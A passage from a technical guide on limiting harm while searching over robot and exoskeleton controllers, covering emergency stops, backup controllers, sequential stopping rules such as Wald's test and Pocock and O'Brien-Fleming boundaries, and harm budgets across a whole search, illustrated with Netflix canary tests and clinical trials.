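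If 20 separate ladders take too long, an offspring well inside the proven safe zone of a tested parent can start at step 2 or 3. This saves time, but it makes the wearer's safety depend on the Lipschitz constant again. Relying on the constant is hardest to justify early in the search, when the operator has the fewest results to check it against.

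## Stopping a harmful candidate early

Some candidates will turn out to be harmful while running, even if the operator raises their exposure carefully. The operator needs a way to end a run before it injures anyone, and a stopping rule, set in advance, for how much evidence from several runs is enough to stop using a candidate.

### Ending a run in time

The simplest protection is a cut-off limit. A brace can switch off its motor if the knee bends past a set angle, for example, or if the harness suddenly takes much of the wearer's weight. The limit has to leave time for the machine to react. A delivery robot must start its emergency stop when a person is still at least this far away:

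d = v · t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 1.9 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 1.09 metres with an automatic sensor that has a delay of 0.1 seconds. With a supervisor who takes 0.75 seconds to press a stop button, it is 2.33 metres, which is too far to avoid hitting someone who steps out of a doorway just ahead.

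The stop button is better suited to harm that develops over several seconds or minutes, such as a worsening limp, and to dangers that no sensor detects. A person wearing an exoskeleton should have a button too, because they will feel pain before anyone else can see it.

Some limits cap the motor's effort instead of stopping the run, and a cap can make the motor push a joint past its target. Many controllers keep a running total of the error between the joint's position and its target, and push harder as the total grows. When the motor is already at its limit, the total keeps growing, so the motor continues to push after the joint has reached its target. This is called windup. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (Mishra, Wu and Xu, 2026) simulates a standard remedy, which reduces the running total in proportion to the gap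 between the effort requested and the effort delivered. An operator who adds a torque cap should screen the candidates again with the cap in place.

Mishra and colleagues also describe a detector that ends a run when the joint's motion starts to diverge, so that bad runs finish quickly and don't distort the data that guide the search. They did not test the detector separately. Before the detector is used, a screen calculates whether a controller is stable and then simulates it briefly. This screen rejected 11.6 per cent of randomly chosen settings before their full evaluation. The design is reasonable to copy, but all of this work was in simulation, so it is weak evidence about real joints.

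Switching a machine off is not always safe. A drone without power falls, and a leg brace that goes limp mid-stride may trip its wearer. These machines need a backup controller, a simple and well-tested policy that takes over when a candidate gets too close to a limit. The safe seed is an obvious choice, but its good record may come only from avoiding the situations that a bad candidate creates. Engineers should test the backup from awkward starting positions, in simulation or on a rig, and set the limit where the backup can still recover.

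### Task priorities

Another approach prevents the dangerous movement instead of interrupting it. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) gave a robot arm a ranked list of tasks, in which avoiding an obstacle ranked above reaching for a target. As the arm moves, a program finds joint speeds that satisfy the first task and uses any remaining freedom of movement for the second. The search changes only the lowest-ranked task. If a random candidate would move the hand straight through the obstacle, the arm goes only as far as the avoidance task allows.

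Each version of the method went through ten simulated searches of up to 300 runs. Four of the ten searches without the avoidance task had a collision, compared with none of the ten that included it. Ten searches without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 26 per cent of searches, so confidence that the method prevents collisions has to come mostly from how it works.

Neither version learned to reach the target. When the researchers added another task that kept the hand on a plane, all ten searches succeeded, after 84 runs on average. With similar restrictions, a real arm learned to grasp a box in about 16 runs and an oddly shaped toy in 39. Restricting the movement can therefore make a search faster as well as safer.

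Lundell and colleagues say that the learned movement can't violate the higher-ranked tasks. This is true only if the program has the obstacles' locations and the arm can avoid them. The arm may be unable to fully satisfy a task, for example if a person moves towards it faster than it can retreat. The program then selects the movement that comes closest to satisfying the task.

### How stopping a run changes its score

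Suppose a search scores control laws by the total energy a wearer uses in two minutes, and lower is better. The first control law uses 300 watts, for a total of 36,000 joules. The second also uses 300 watts, but the toe drags on the floor and a sensor ends the run after 20 seconds, at a total of 6,000 joules. The search therefore scores the dangerous control law as the better one and uses it as a parent for new candidates.

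If the score is a reward that builds up during the run, stopping early lowers it and so penalizes the candidate. To avoid relying on how the score is defined, the operator can rank every stopped run below every completed one. This suits CMA-ES but not a Gaussian process, which models sudden drops in score poorly. With either method, the operator should record when and why each run stopped, separately from its score.

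Backup controllers also distort the score. If the emergency brake prevents 20 crashes by a fast delivery robot in one round and the round continues, the robot may still outscore a more careful one. After a few generations, the whole population may depend on the brake. These policies would be dangerous if the brake's sensor failed or somebody removed the brake after the search.

Each rescue should therefore count against the candidate. Rescues happen more often than injuries, so including them in the stopping rules below reveals a bad candidate sooner.

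### Why repeated looks mislead

One stumble may be bad luck, so the operator usually has to compare a new candidate's record with an old one's. Suppose the two are equally safe. If the operator compares them once, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. If they look repeatedly as the data come in, and stop at the first significant difference, the chance rises:

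| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The measured difference drifts up and down by chance, so each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing five separate sets of data, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would give a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Five looks at the same growing set give a lower chance, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. An operator who kept looking forever would eventually get a false alarm.

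*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix, where engineers compared new versions of the company's software with old ones. Developers repeatedly applied tests designed for a single use, hoping to catch faults early. The resulting false alarms sent people looking for faults that did not exist, which can erode trust in the tests. People who have seen many false alarms about safety are more likely to ignore a real one.

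### Boundaries for planned looks

If the operator decides in advance how many looks to take, each look can demand stronger evidence so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5 per cent. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same stricter level at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a boundary that is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. For five looks, the difference counts as significant if its p-value is below these levels:

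| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Suppose 100 people have used each of two control laws by the first look, and 10 of those using the old one have stumbled. Pocock's boundary stops the new control law if at least 23 of its users have stumbled, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires at least 38. That stricter early threshold leaves O'Brien and Fleming's final test almost as sensitive as a single test at the end would have been.

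Both methods assume a fixed schedule of looks. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, is more flexible. The operator treats the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm as a budget and chooses in advance a curve that sets how much of it they may spend by the time a given share of the data has arrived. A curve that resembles Pocock's boundary allows about 1.5 percentage points on the first fifth of the data, while one that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's allows about a thousandth of a percentage point. The number and timing of the looks can then change, but not in response to the results. If the operator added a look because yesterday's results seemed worrying, the 5 per cent limit on false alarms would no longer be guaranteed.

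In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) compared these boundaries with their own method at Meta. Under each design, a test could stop early, either to launch a change or to abandon it. In simulation, tests that would otherwise last 14 days took on average 9.4 days with Pocock's boundary, 9.0 with O'Brien and Fleming's and 8.2 with the new method. However, a test that never crossed a boundary could last 17 to 21 days. On about 2,000 real online tests, the new method averaged 8.0 days. The first look at the results came on day five, which is sensible for a product decision but too late for a candidate that may injure people on day one.

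The Meta researchers also had to correct for seeing the same users every day, since each extra day then adds less information than a day of new users would. They replace the number of days, t, with an effective number:

effective days = t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days)

If the results of any two days have a correlation of 0.1, 14 days of data provide only about as much information as 6 independent days. The same problem arises in an exoskeleton study where the same few people walk repeatedly. A stopping boundary that ignores this correlation will produce too many false alarms.

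### Less evidence for harm than for benefit

Researchers usually require less evidence to stop a clinical trial for harm than for benefit. They may lose a useful treatment by wrongly stopping for harm, but continuing with a harmful one would keep hurting participants. Researchers who stop early for benefit also have to convince doctors who will give the treatment to many more people, and luck has probably inflated their estimate of the benefit. One common arrangement is therefore to use a stopping boundary like Pocock's for harm and one like O'Brien and Fleming's, which is stricter early in the trial, for benefit.

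The case for a lenient harm boundary is even stronger in an evolutionary search than in a drug trial. Wrongly discarding a candidate wastes only a few runs, and the next generation will bring more candidates, whereas a drug that researchers wrongly abandon may have taken years to develop. The operator also seldom has reason to stop early for benefit, since a candidate that is doing well can finish its evaluation.

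### Counting harm events

When each run either causes a harm event or does not, the operator can check the evidence after every run with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose the operator accepts a harm rate of 1 per cent and wants to discard candidates with a rate of 5 per cent or more. After k harm events in n runs, the test compares how well the two rates explain the results:

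L = (0.05 / 0.01)ᵏ × (0.95 / 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A bad candidate here causes harm in 5 per cent of runs, and a good one in 1 per cent. L is the probability of the results so far for a bad candidate divided by their probability for a good one. Each harm event multiplies L by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.96. The operator discards the candidate when L reaches 20, so any sequence of results that leads to a discard is at least 20 times as probable for a bad candidate as for a good one. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 for a bad candidate, and therefore to at most 1/20 for a good one. The chance of wrongly discarding a good candidate is thus at most 5 per cent, however long the test continues.

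Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a simple tally. Each harm event adds 1.609, each clean run subtracts 0.041, and the operator discards the candidate when the tally reaches 2.996. This gives a rule that fits on a card:

| Harm events | Discard if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 2 | 7 runs |
| 3 | 47 runs |
| 4 | 87 runs |
| 5 | 127 runs |

A bad candidate's tally rises by an average of 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041 = 0.0413 per run, so it takes at least 73 runs and 3.6 harm events on average to reach the limit. The true averages are about 87 runs and 4.4 harm events, because the last harm event usually carries the tally past the limit.

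That is a lot of harm for one candidate. If four of the 200 candidates in a search are this bad and each runs until the rule discards it, they will cause more than 17 harm events between them. There are two ways to make the rule faster:

- Accept more wrongful discards. If the operator allows a 20 per cent chance of discarding a good candidate, a bad one lasts about 55 runs on average and causes 2.8 harm events.
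- Set a lower acceptable rate. If good candidates cause harm in only 0.1 per cent of runs, one harm event multiplies L by 50, so one event within the first 19 runs is enough for a discard. A bad candidate then lasts about 28 runs on average and causes 1.4 harm events.

The second option works only if candidates that safe really exist. Otherwise the rule will discard nearly everything.

Many evolutionary searches give each candidate too few runs for the test to help. With five runs each, the rule in the table would catch only 2.3 per cent of the bad candidates. The operator could apply it to a whole family of similar candidates instead, since siblings often share faults. If a harm event means a serious injury, however, it is better to discard the candidate at once. A candidate with a 1 per cent harm rate would then have an 18 per cent chance of wrongful removal during a 20-run evaluation,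 which an evolutionary search can afford. (The next section covers how such errors add up over many candidates.)

### A limit on total exposure

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to a whole set of options. It proves that the operator will eventually discard every unsafe option with probability one, and that the expected number of runs spent on unsafe options is finite. By contrast, when an operator searches for the *best* option, the expected number of runs spent on inferior ones keeps growing for as long as the search continues.

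According to the theorem, the expected exposure is at most

M × (1 + ln(1/α) / D)

where M is the number of unsafe options and α is the accepted chance of discarding a good one. D is the average rise in the tally per run for an option exactly at the unsafe rate, which is 0.0413 in the example above. This gives 74 runs for each unsafe option, but the true average is about 87, so the published limit is too low. The proof treats the last run before a discard as an average run, when it is always a harm event. Correcting this step changes the limit to M × (ln(1/α) + ln(p₁/p₀)) / D, where p₁ is the unsafe rate and p₀ the acceptable one. The corrected limit is 112 runs per unsafe option. The exposure is still finite, so the main conclusion holds.

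Finite exposure can still be very large if the two rates are close together. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) try an earlier version of the test on three simulated machines that fail 20 per cent of the time, with the unsafe rate set at 10 per cent and the acceptable rate at 8 per cent. The test needs at least 111 runs and 22 failures on average to discard each machine, even though the machines fail at twice the unsafe rate. A machine that fails exactly 10 per cent of the time would last at least 1,180 runs.

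The test also provides no definite guarantee for candidates with harm rates between the two. In the example with 1 and 5 per cent, it will eventually discard any candidate with a harm rate above 2.5 per cent, but a candidate at 3 per cent stays in use for at least 362 runs on average and causes about 11 harm events before it is discarded. Candidates below 2.5 per cent may stay in use forever.

Castellano and colleagues also analyse a stricter rule for operators who accept no harm, which discards a candidate at its first harm event. The rule never removes a perfectly safe candidate, and each unsafe one causes at most one harm event. Suppose a generation has 20 candidates, of which four cause harm in 5 per cent of runs and the rest never do. On average, the operator will run the four unsafe candidates a total of 80 times before discarding them all. But if the operator picks each run's candidate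 at random from those that remain, this takes about 750 runs on average, including runs of safe candidates, and few searches keep one generation for that long.

The theorem assumes a fixed list of options, each with a constant harm rate. It also assumes that runs are independent and that the operator sees any harm immediately after the run. To find every unsafe option in finite time, the operator must keep trying every remaining option.

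The first assumption fails in an evolutionary search, because each generation brings new candidates, some of which may be unsafe. The exposure per unsafe candidate is still limited, but the total can grow for as long as the search runs. The second assumption fails when wearers tire, and the last fails when an injury doesn't appear until the next morning.

### Looking at any time

Wald's test requires the operator to name two harm rates in advance. A confidence sequence is more general and gives a range of plausible values for the harm rate after every observation. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at one planned look, whereas with a 95 per cent confidence sequence there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every range contains it, from the first observation onwards. The operator can therefore look at any time, including after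 a worrying result, and stop as soon as the range contains no acceptable values.

An always-valid range is wider than an ordinary one. Lindon and colleagues use formulas for the share of users whose video loads within any given time. With 1,000 users, the ordinary range extends about 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, and the always-valid one about 8.7. Narrowing the always-valid range to 4.3 points either side would take about four times as much data.

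Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, describe a version for counts, such as the number of errors that two versions of a program produce. Errors are more frequent at busy times of day, which complicates most comparisons. But if half the users have each version and the versions are equally reliable, the next error is equally likely to come from either one at any time of day, like the toss of a coin. The test compares this 50:50 split with an average over all possible splits:

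L = 2ⁿ × a! × b! / (n + 1)!

Here a is the number of errors from the new version, b is the number from the old one and n is their total. As in Wald's test, stopping when L reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent. The operator stops the new version if it makes all of the first eight errors, or 11 of the first 12. To get a confidence sequence, the operator repeats the test for every possible split and keeps the splits that the test does not rule out.

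A simpler test, *YEAST* (2024), stops a change when its running total of harm passes a constant limit, which the operator can check after every event up to a planned maximum. In the standard mathematical setting, this is the same as O'Brien and Fleming's boundary with continuous checking. If the operator plans for 400 errors in total and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the test stops the new version once it has produced about 40 more errors than the old one. The test uses the data well over the full period, but it reacts slowly to a severe fault, which the coin-toss test could catch after eight errors. When early harm matters most, the coin-toss test's faster reaction is probably worth some loss of sensitivity later.

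### Eleven seconds at Netflix

Netflix compares software versions using a canary test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version and a similar group keeps the old one. Lindon and colleagues describe two faults that their method caught, with the chance of a false alarm set at 1 per cent.

In the first, videos took longer to start after the user pressed play. The test detected the change after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, it showed that the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. The test covers the whole range of delays, not only the average, because users with slow connections suffer most when the longest delays increase.

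In the second case, a bug stopped videos from playing at all on some devices. The test detected it in 11 seconds, while the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. If users arrived at a steady rate, the previous method would have exposed about 160 times as many of them to the bug.

The test detected the bug because the number of successful starts fell. A device that fails may not report the failure, so a system that counts only errors can miss the worst faults. Similarly, a robot can send a regular signal that all is well, and the operator can treat a missing signal as a reason to stop.

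Such speed depends on heavy traffic and a large effect. Showing that a new version is *not* worse takes far more data. To rule out a difference of 10 percentage points anywhere in the range of delays, the formulas may require about 13,000 observations of each version. Netflix can collect that many quickly, but an exoskeleton laboratory can't, so it will mostly use these methods to catch severe faults.

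### Automatic shutdown

Online companies can connect such a test directly to the release system. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how a streaming company halts a faulty release and returns users to the previous version. The tests are shorter because they adjust for how each device performed before the change, which removes some of the random variation. An evolutionary search on a website can also stop a harmful candidate this way if it keeps the safe seed running throughout, as both the comparison and the version to return to.

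People often hesitate to stop a test when its stopping rule is met. Perini and colleagues describe experimenters who wait for more data to confirm an early result. If experimenters ignore a signal to abandon a change, the change gets extra chances to cross the upper boundary by luck, and the limit on false positives no longer holds. Perini and colleagues recommend that software carry out the decision automatically unless a data-quality check specified in advance fails.

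If data are missing or corrupted, it is reasonable to wait before launching a change to everyone. But a candidate that is already running may be the cause of the missing data, so it is safer to pause it until someone has found out what happened.

Only some signals justify an automatic shutdown. The system in *AgentX* blocks severe damage, sends moderate damage to review, and only records changes in less important measurements. It can also extend a test instead of keeping or discarding the candidate. This is sensible when evidence about watch time is weak, but it increases exposure, so it is a poor response to a possible injury. In that case, the candidate should stop first, and the people responsible can then decide whether it may run again.

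## Limiting and checking total harm across the whole search

A stopping rule limits the harm from one candidate, but a search may try hundreds. Suppose a search tries 200 candidates, of which 20 are bad and cause harm in 5 per cent of their runs, while the other 180 cause harm in 1 per cent. Under Wald's test from the previous section, each bad candidate causes at least 3.6 harm events on average before the operator discards it, so all 20 cause at least about 73. With the more exact average of 4.4, the total is 88. The test also wrongly discards up to 5 per cent of the good candidates on average, which is up to nine of them.

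Together, the good candidates can do even more harm. If each gets 87 runs, the average for a bad one, they cause about 157 harm events. The test does not prevent these events, because the operator agreed to accept a harm rate of 1 per cent. The operator therefore needs separate limits for the search as a whole.

### Capping runs and dividing the budget

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of runs per candidate. With five runs each, the search has 1,000 runs. The bad candidates cause about 5 harm events and the good ones about 9, for a total of about 14. Fewer runs per candidate make the scores noisier. The cap also has to apply to a candidate's total runs across all generations. If the search gives surviving parents five new runs in every generation, one bad parent could get 50.

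Suppose the harm events are stumbles that a harness catches, and the safety budget is 20 for the whole search. If the true expected number is 14, the search has about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 20. If the operator divided the budget equally, with two stumbles for each of ten generations, and halted the search at the third stumble in any generation, 84 per cent of searches would be halted even if the candidates were no worse than planned.

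It is better to limit the running total of harm and allow some slack early. In the schedule below, each limit applies from the end of the previous row's generation. The last two columns give the chance of reaching each limit separately, ignoring earlier halts.

| Up to the end of generation | Expected total | Halt when the total reaches | Chance if 10% of candidates are bad | Chance if 50% are bad |
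|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 8 | 0.8% | 26% |
| 5 | 7 | 14 | 1.3% | 64% |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 8% | 98% |

A search that goes to plan has at most about a 10 per cent chance of an unnecessary halt. The operator can check the total after every run without raising that chance, because the total never goes down. If several wearers walk at once, the operator should also count each run in progress as a possible stumble. After 18 stumbles, for example, at most two wearers can walk at once. These limits suit minor harm, but a single serious injury should halt the search whatever the total.

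A search can also become more cautious as its budget runs down. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, set a minimum probability that the next candidate is safe, and change it after every evaluation. The program converts the probability to a position z on the bell curve and adds

(2.33 − z) · F / b − (2.33 + z) · b / 2t

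where F is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures left and t is the number of evaluations left. Suppose the required probability is 50 per cent, a failure has just happened and 80 evaluations remain. If the budget still allows ten failures, the requirement rises to 53 per cent. With two left it rises to 87 per cent, and with one left to 99 per cent. A series of safe results lowers it again. At 50 per cent or below, the program doesn't enforce the minimum and only favours candidates that are more likely to be safe.

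This made the budget last longer in tests that allowed 10 failures in 100 evaluations. On a problem with ten settings, the method completed an average of 28 safe evaluations, compared with 15 and 16 for two methods that ignored the budget. A search that used all 100 evaluations within its budget would have had at least 90 safe ones, so these searches must usually have used up their 10 allowed failures early. On an easier problem with six settings, the method averaged 90 safe evaluations.

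### Pooling harm events

Some faults affect every candidate. Suppose a worn strap on the brace raises the harm rate of all 20 candidates in a generation to 5 per cent. Testing each candidate separately over five runs has only a 37 per cent chance of discarding even one of them, and even then the other 19 would stay in use.

The operator can detect the strap sooner by applying Wald's test to all the runs together. If 10 per cent of candidates are bad, the planned rate over all runs is 1.4 per cent. To distinguish that from 5 per cent, each harm event adds 1.273 to the tally and each clean run subtracts 0.037. The whole search halts when the tally reaches 2.996, which gives this rule:

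| Harm events, all candidates together | Halt if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 runs |
| 4 | 60 runs |
| 5 | 95 runs |
| 6 | 130 runs |

If the strap is worn from the start, this takes at least 106 runs and 5.3 harm events on average, or just over one generation. The chance of a false alarm over the whole search is only approximately 5 per cent, because several harm events may come from the same bad candidate.

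The rule reacts much more slowly if the strap wears out halfway through. After 500 runs at the planned rate, the tally averages about −9.4, and reaching the limit would take about 440 more runs and 22 more harm events, which is more harm than the whole budget allows. A standard remedy, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, resets the tally to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that earlier runs without harm don't delay the detection of a new fault. False alarms then become more likely the longer the search runs, but checking a strap takes little effort.

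Regulators also pool harm across products. In July 2025 the FDA, the US drug regulator, halted Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy after three patients died, apparently from liver failure. Two of them had received Elevidys, an approved treatment for a different muscular dystrophy, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta LGMD trials all hit by FDA hold*. The third was in one of the trials. All three had received treatments that used the same type of virus to carry a gene into the body. Separate counts for each product would have split the deaths into a group of two and a single case. The FDA also asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, but the company refused that day.

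An operator can pool harm this way only if the records list what the candidates have in common, including their parents, the machine, the software version and the person who fitted the brace.

### Credit for safe runs

Online companies often care about total revenue and can accept a few bad pages if good ones make up for them. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its usual revenue at any time. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one chosen. The conservative version adds a condition that must hold after every round t:

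total expected earnings so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

Here μ₀ is the average earned by the usual page and α is the share the company can afford to lose. If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the company must earn an average of at least 0.45 per visitor. Anything above that is credit:

| Page shown | Average earnings | Change in credit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual page | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| A better page | 0.6 | +0.15 |
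| A worse page | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| A new page, in the worst case | 0 | −0.45 |

Nine visitors to the usual page earn 0.45 in credit, enough to show a new page once even if it earns nothing. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates a range for each page's average earnings and picks the page with the highest upper limit. It then uses the lower limits to calculate the lowest credit the company could have after showing that page. If that is zero or more, the visitor sees the chosen page, and otherwise the usual one. With high probability, the condition holds at every round. Wu and colleagues also show that this method loses much less in earnings than saving up all the credit before exploring.

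The same rule works badly when the loss is an injury, because earlier safe runs don't make a later injury any less serious. Suppose a run scores 1 if nobody gets hurt and 0 otherwise, the safe seed averages 0.99, and α is 0.05. After 1,000 runs of the safe seed, the search has 49.5 in credit. Each harmful run uses up 0.94, so the rule would allow 52 runs in a row that each injure someone.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that methods with a safe fallback usually assume that there is a limit on how bad any single step can be and that the baseline has a known safety margin. A death breaks the first assumption if no amount of credit can offset it.

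Other versions of the rule restrict the credit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every round to reach the fixed share of the baseline, so a search can't save credit. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) lets the operator set a starting reserve, but data from before the search earn no credit. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the total expected loss to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the permitted loss, whereas a fixed share would multiply it by a thousand. All these limits apply to expected results, so an unlucky search can still do worse.

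Limits on the share of unsafe candidates have a similar weakness. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents a search method that keeps this share below a chosen level without assuming anything about the safety function, if safety measurements are exact. A second version allows for noisy measurements and keeps the share below that level with a chosen probability. The search requires a wider safety margin after each unsafe candidate and a slightly narrower one after each safe candidate. If violations become too frequent, only the safe seeds qualify. The level can't be zero, because no method can guarantee zero violations without an assumption about the safety function.

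A guaranteed limit on the share of unsafe candidates is stronger than a budget that the search only tries to respect. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier methods with an explicit budget of violations gave no formal guarantee. But the number of unsafe candidates that a fixed share permits grows with the length of the search. A limit of 2 per cent permits 4 in a search of 200 and 20 in a search of 1,000. An operator who cares about the number of people hurt should fix the length of the search and calculate how many unsafe candidates the limit permits.

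Averages over time can also hide harm. Suppose a laboratory allows two stumbles a day, and its wearers alternate between four stumbles one day and none the next. Over ten days the average is two, although the laboratory exceeded its limit on five of them. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, add up only the excess, which is ten stumbles in this example. Their algorithm chooses among ready-made controllers and puts extra weight on safety whenever it estimates that harm would exceed the limit, even if the earlier record is good. In simulated tests with a quadrotor and a building's heating system, the total excess was 6 to 9 times lower than with methods that let good rounds offset bad ones, and performance was similar or better.

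The credit rule is still useful for lost sales or extra energy use. Injuries need a separate budget that safe runs can't refill.

### Trials with several arms and stages

Some clinical trials test several treatments at once and drop the weak ones along the way, much as one generation of a search does. In these multi-arm multi-stage trials, each group of patients, or arm, gets a different treatment, and every treatment is compared with the same control arm. Royston, Barthel and colleagues (2011), in *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines*, trace these trials to a two-stage design from 2003.

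STAMPEDE, a trial for men with advanced prostate cancer, began in 2005 with five treatment arms and a control arm that received standard hormone therapy. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial's three interim analyses. Each analysis compared the rate of treatment failure in each treatment arm with the rate in the control arm. The ratio of the two rates is the hazard ratio, and a value below 1 favours the new treatment.

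| Interim analysis | Failures needed in the control arm | Hazard ratio needed to continue | Chance that a treatment with no benefit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | below 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 215 | below 0.92 | 25% |
| 3 | 334 | below 0.89 | 10% |

The final analysis was of survival, and took place after 400 deaths in the control arm. A treatment that really cut the failure rate by a quarter had a 95 per cent chance of passing each interim analysis. The early thresholds were lenient because there was little data, and they rose as the evidence improved.

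At the second analysis, the drug celecoxib had a hazard ratio of 0.98 and showed no clear sign of harm, but in April 2011 the trial closed both arms that used it. The team had planned for such a closure months earlier, including what to do if an arm proved dangerous. They stopped assigning patients to those arms the same day and kept following the patients already in them.

Even so, 120 more patients joined the trial in the two months between the data cut-off and the review. About 34 of them would have gone into the celecoxib arms, since the control arm received two patients for every one in each treatment arm. That delay is acceptable for a drug that does little good, but detecting harm requires a faster check that doesn't wait for the planned analyses.

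A brace search could use stages too. Instead of five runs for each of 20 candidates, the operator could give all 20 two runs, the best ten another three, and the best five another five. This takes 95 runs instead of 100 and gives each finalist ten. However, if dangerous candidates score well enough to reach the final stage, as the fast delivery robot did, they get twice as many runs as they would under an equal split. The operator should therefore remove candidates with poor safety scores at each stage before ranking the rest.

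STAMPEDE also added new arms, starting with the drug abiraterone in November 2011. It compares each new arm only with control patients who joined over the same period, because care and patients change over time. A search should likewise compare new candidates only with runs of its safe seed from the same period. Wearers have had more practice by the eighth generation than in the first, so comparing new candidates with old runs of the seed would make the candidates look safer than they are.

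Sharing a control arm means a trial needs fewer patients, but it also makes the errors in the comparisons correlated. If the safe seed does worse than usual by chance one day, every candidate tested that day looks better than it should. In *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020) consider two treatments, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of a false success. They calculate that the chance of at least one false success is about 5 per cent with separate control arms, and 4.5 per cent with a fully shared control arm of the same size as each treatment arm. The number of comparisons therefore affects this chance much more than sharing the control arm does.

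Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues argue that researchers needn't adjust for the number of comparisons when the treatments are unrelated, since nobody would adjust if the treatments were tested in separate trials. They think an adjustment may be necessary for several doses of one drug, because each dose is another chance for the same drug to look good. The candidates in a search are more like the doses, because they are variations on one design and the operator keeps whichever looks best. Holding the chance of any false success to 5 per cent over 200 candidates requires testing each one at the 0.025 per cent level.

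### Errors over a stream of tests

An operator may not know in advance how many candidates a search will test. One solution is to divide a fixed total error rate into ever smaller portions, for example 2.5 per cent for the first test, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, but the tenth test is allowed only 0.005 per cent, so hardly any candidate can pass it. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) recommends setting an upper limit on the number of tests where possible. The operator can then divide the total equally, which wastes less of it.

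In other methods, each test uses up some of the error allowance, and each discovery, meaning a test that finds an apparent effect, restores some. These methods limit the expected share of discoveries that are false. In a database of 172,328 tests on genetically altered mice, a method with a fixed allowance found 795 apparent effects of the altered genes, while three of the newer methods found between 8,517 and 14,268.

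Whether a limit on false discoveries suits a search depends on what counts as a discovery. If a discovery means accepting a candidate as safe, a 5 per cent limit permits an average of about 5 unsafe candidates among 100 accepted. Earlier acceptances also make later tests less strict, which Robertson and colleagues call piggybacking. Like the conservative bandit's credit, this is unsuitable for serious injuries. Fixed spending is better when accepting one unsafe candidate could be disastrous.

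In a test for harm, a false discovery only means stopping a good candidate. Correcting for all 200 tests by making each one stricter would save some of the nine good candidates but allow more harm from the bad ones. The operator should therefore correct for the number of tests when accepting candidates, but usually not when stopping them.

Most of the earn-back methods are also proven only for tests that are independent or related in certain ways. *e-GAI* (2025) says that these conditions rarely hold in practice and develops versions for more general dependence using e-values, a measure of evidence that includes L in Wald's test. An evolutionary search needs these versions because siblings share settings and the results of one test determine which candidates the next one covers.

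### Checking whether the limit held

After the search, someone should check the harm count against the original records, first accounting for every candidate and every run. If the search created 200 candidates, 14 failed screening and the score file contains 183, three are missing. The machine's own counter or motor hours can reveal runs that were never logged.

Aborted runs are especially likely to be missing from the record, because people often remove them from the scores. Suppose a search has 1,000 runs and 20 harm events, and 12 of those events happened in 40 runs that somebody stopped early. A reviewer who sees only completed runs will find 8 events in 960 runs, or about 0.8 per cent, while the rate across all runs is 2 per cent.

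Some harm appears after the search has finished. One patient in the Sarepta trials died 80 days after treatment, according to the FDA. The plan should set a follow-up period, and the final count of harm should come after that period has ended for everyone, including people who withdrew or used candidates that were later discarded. If 1,000 runs look harmless but only 700 have completed follow-up, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43 per cent, not 0.3 per cent.

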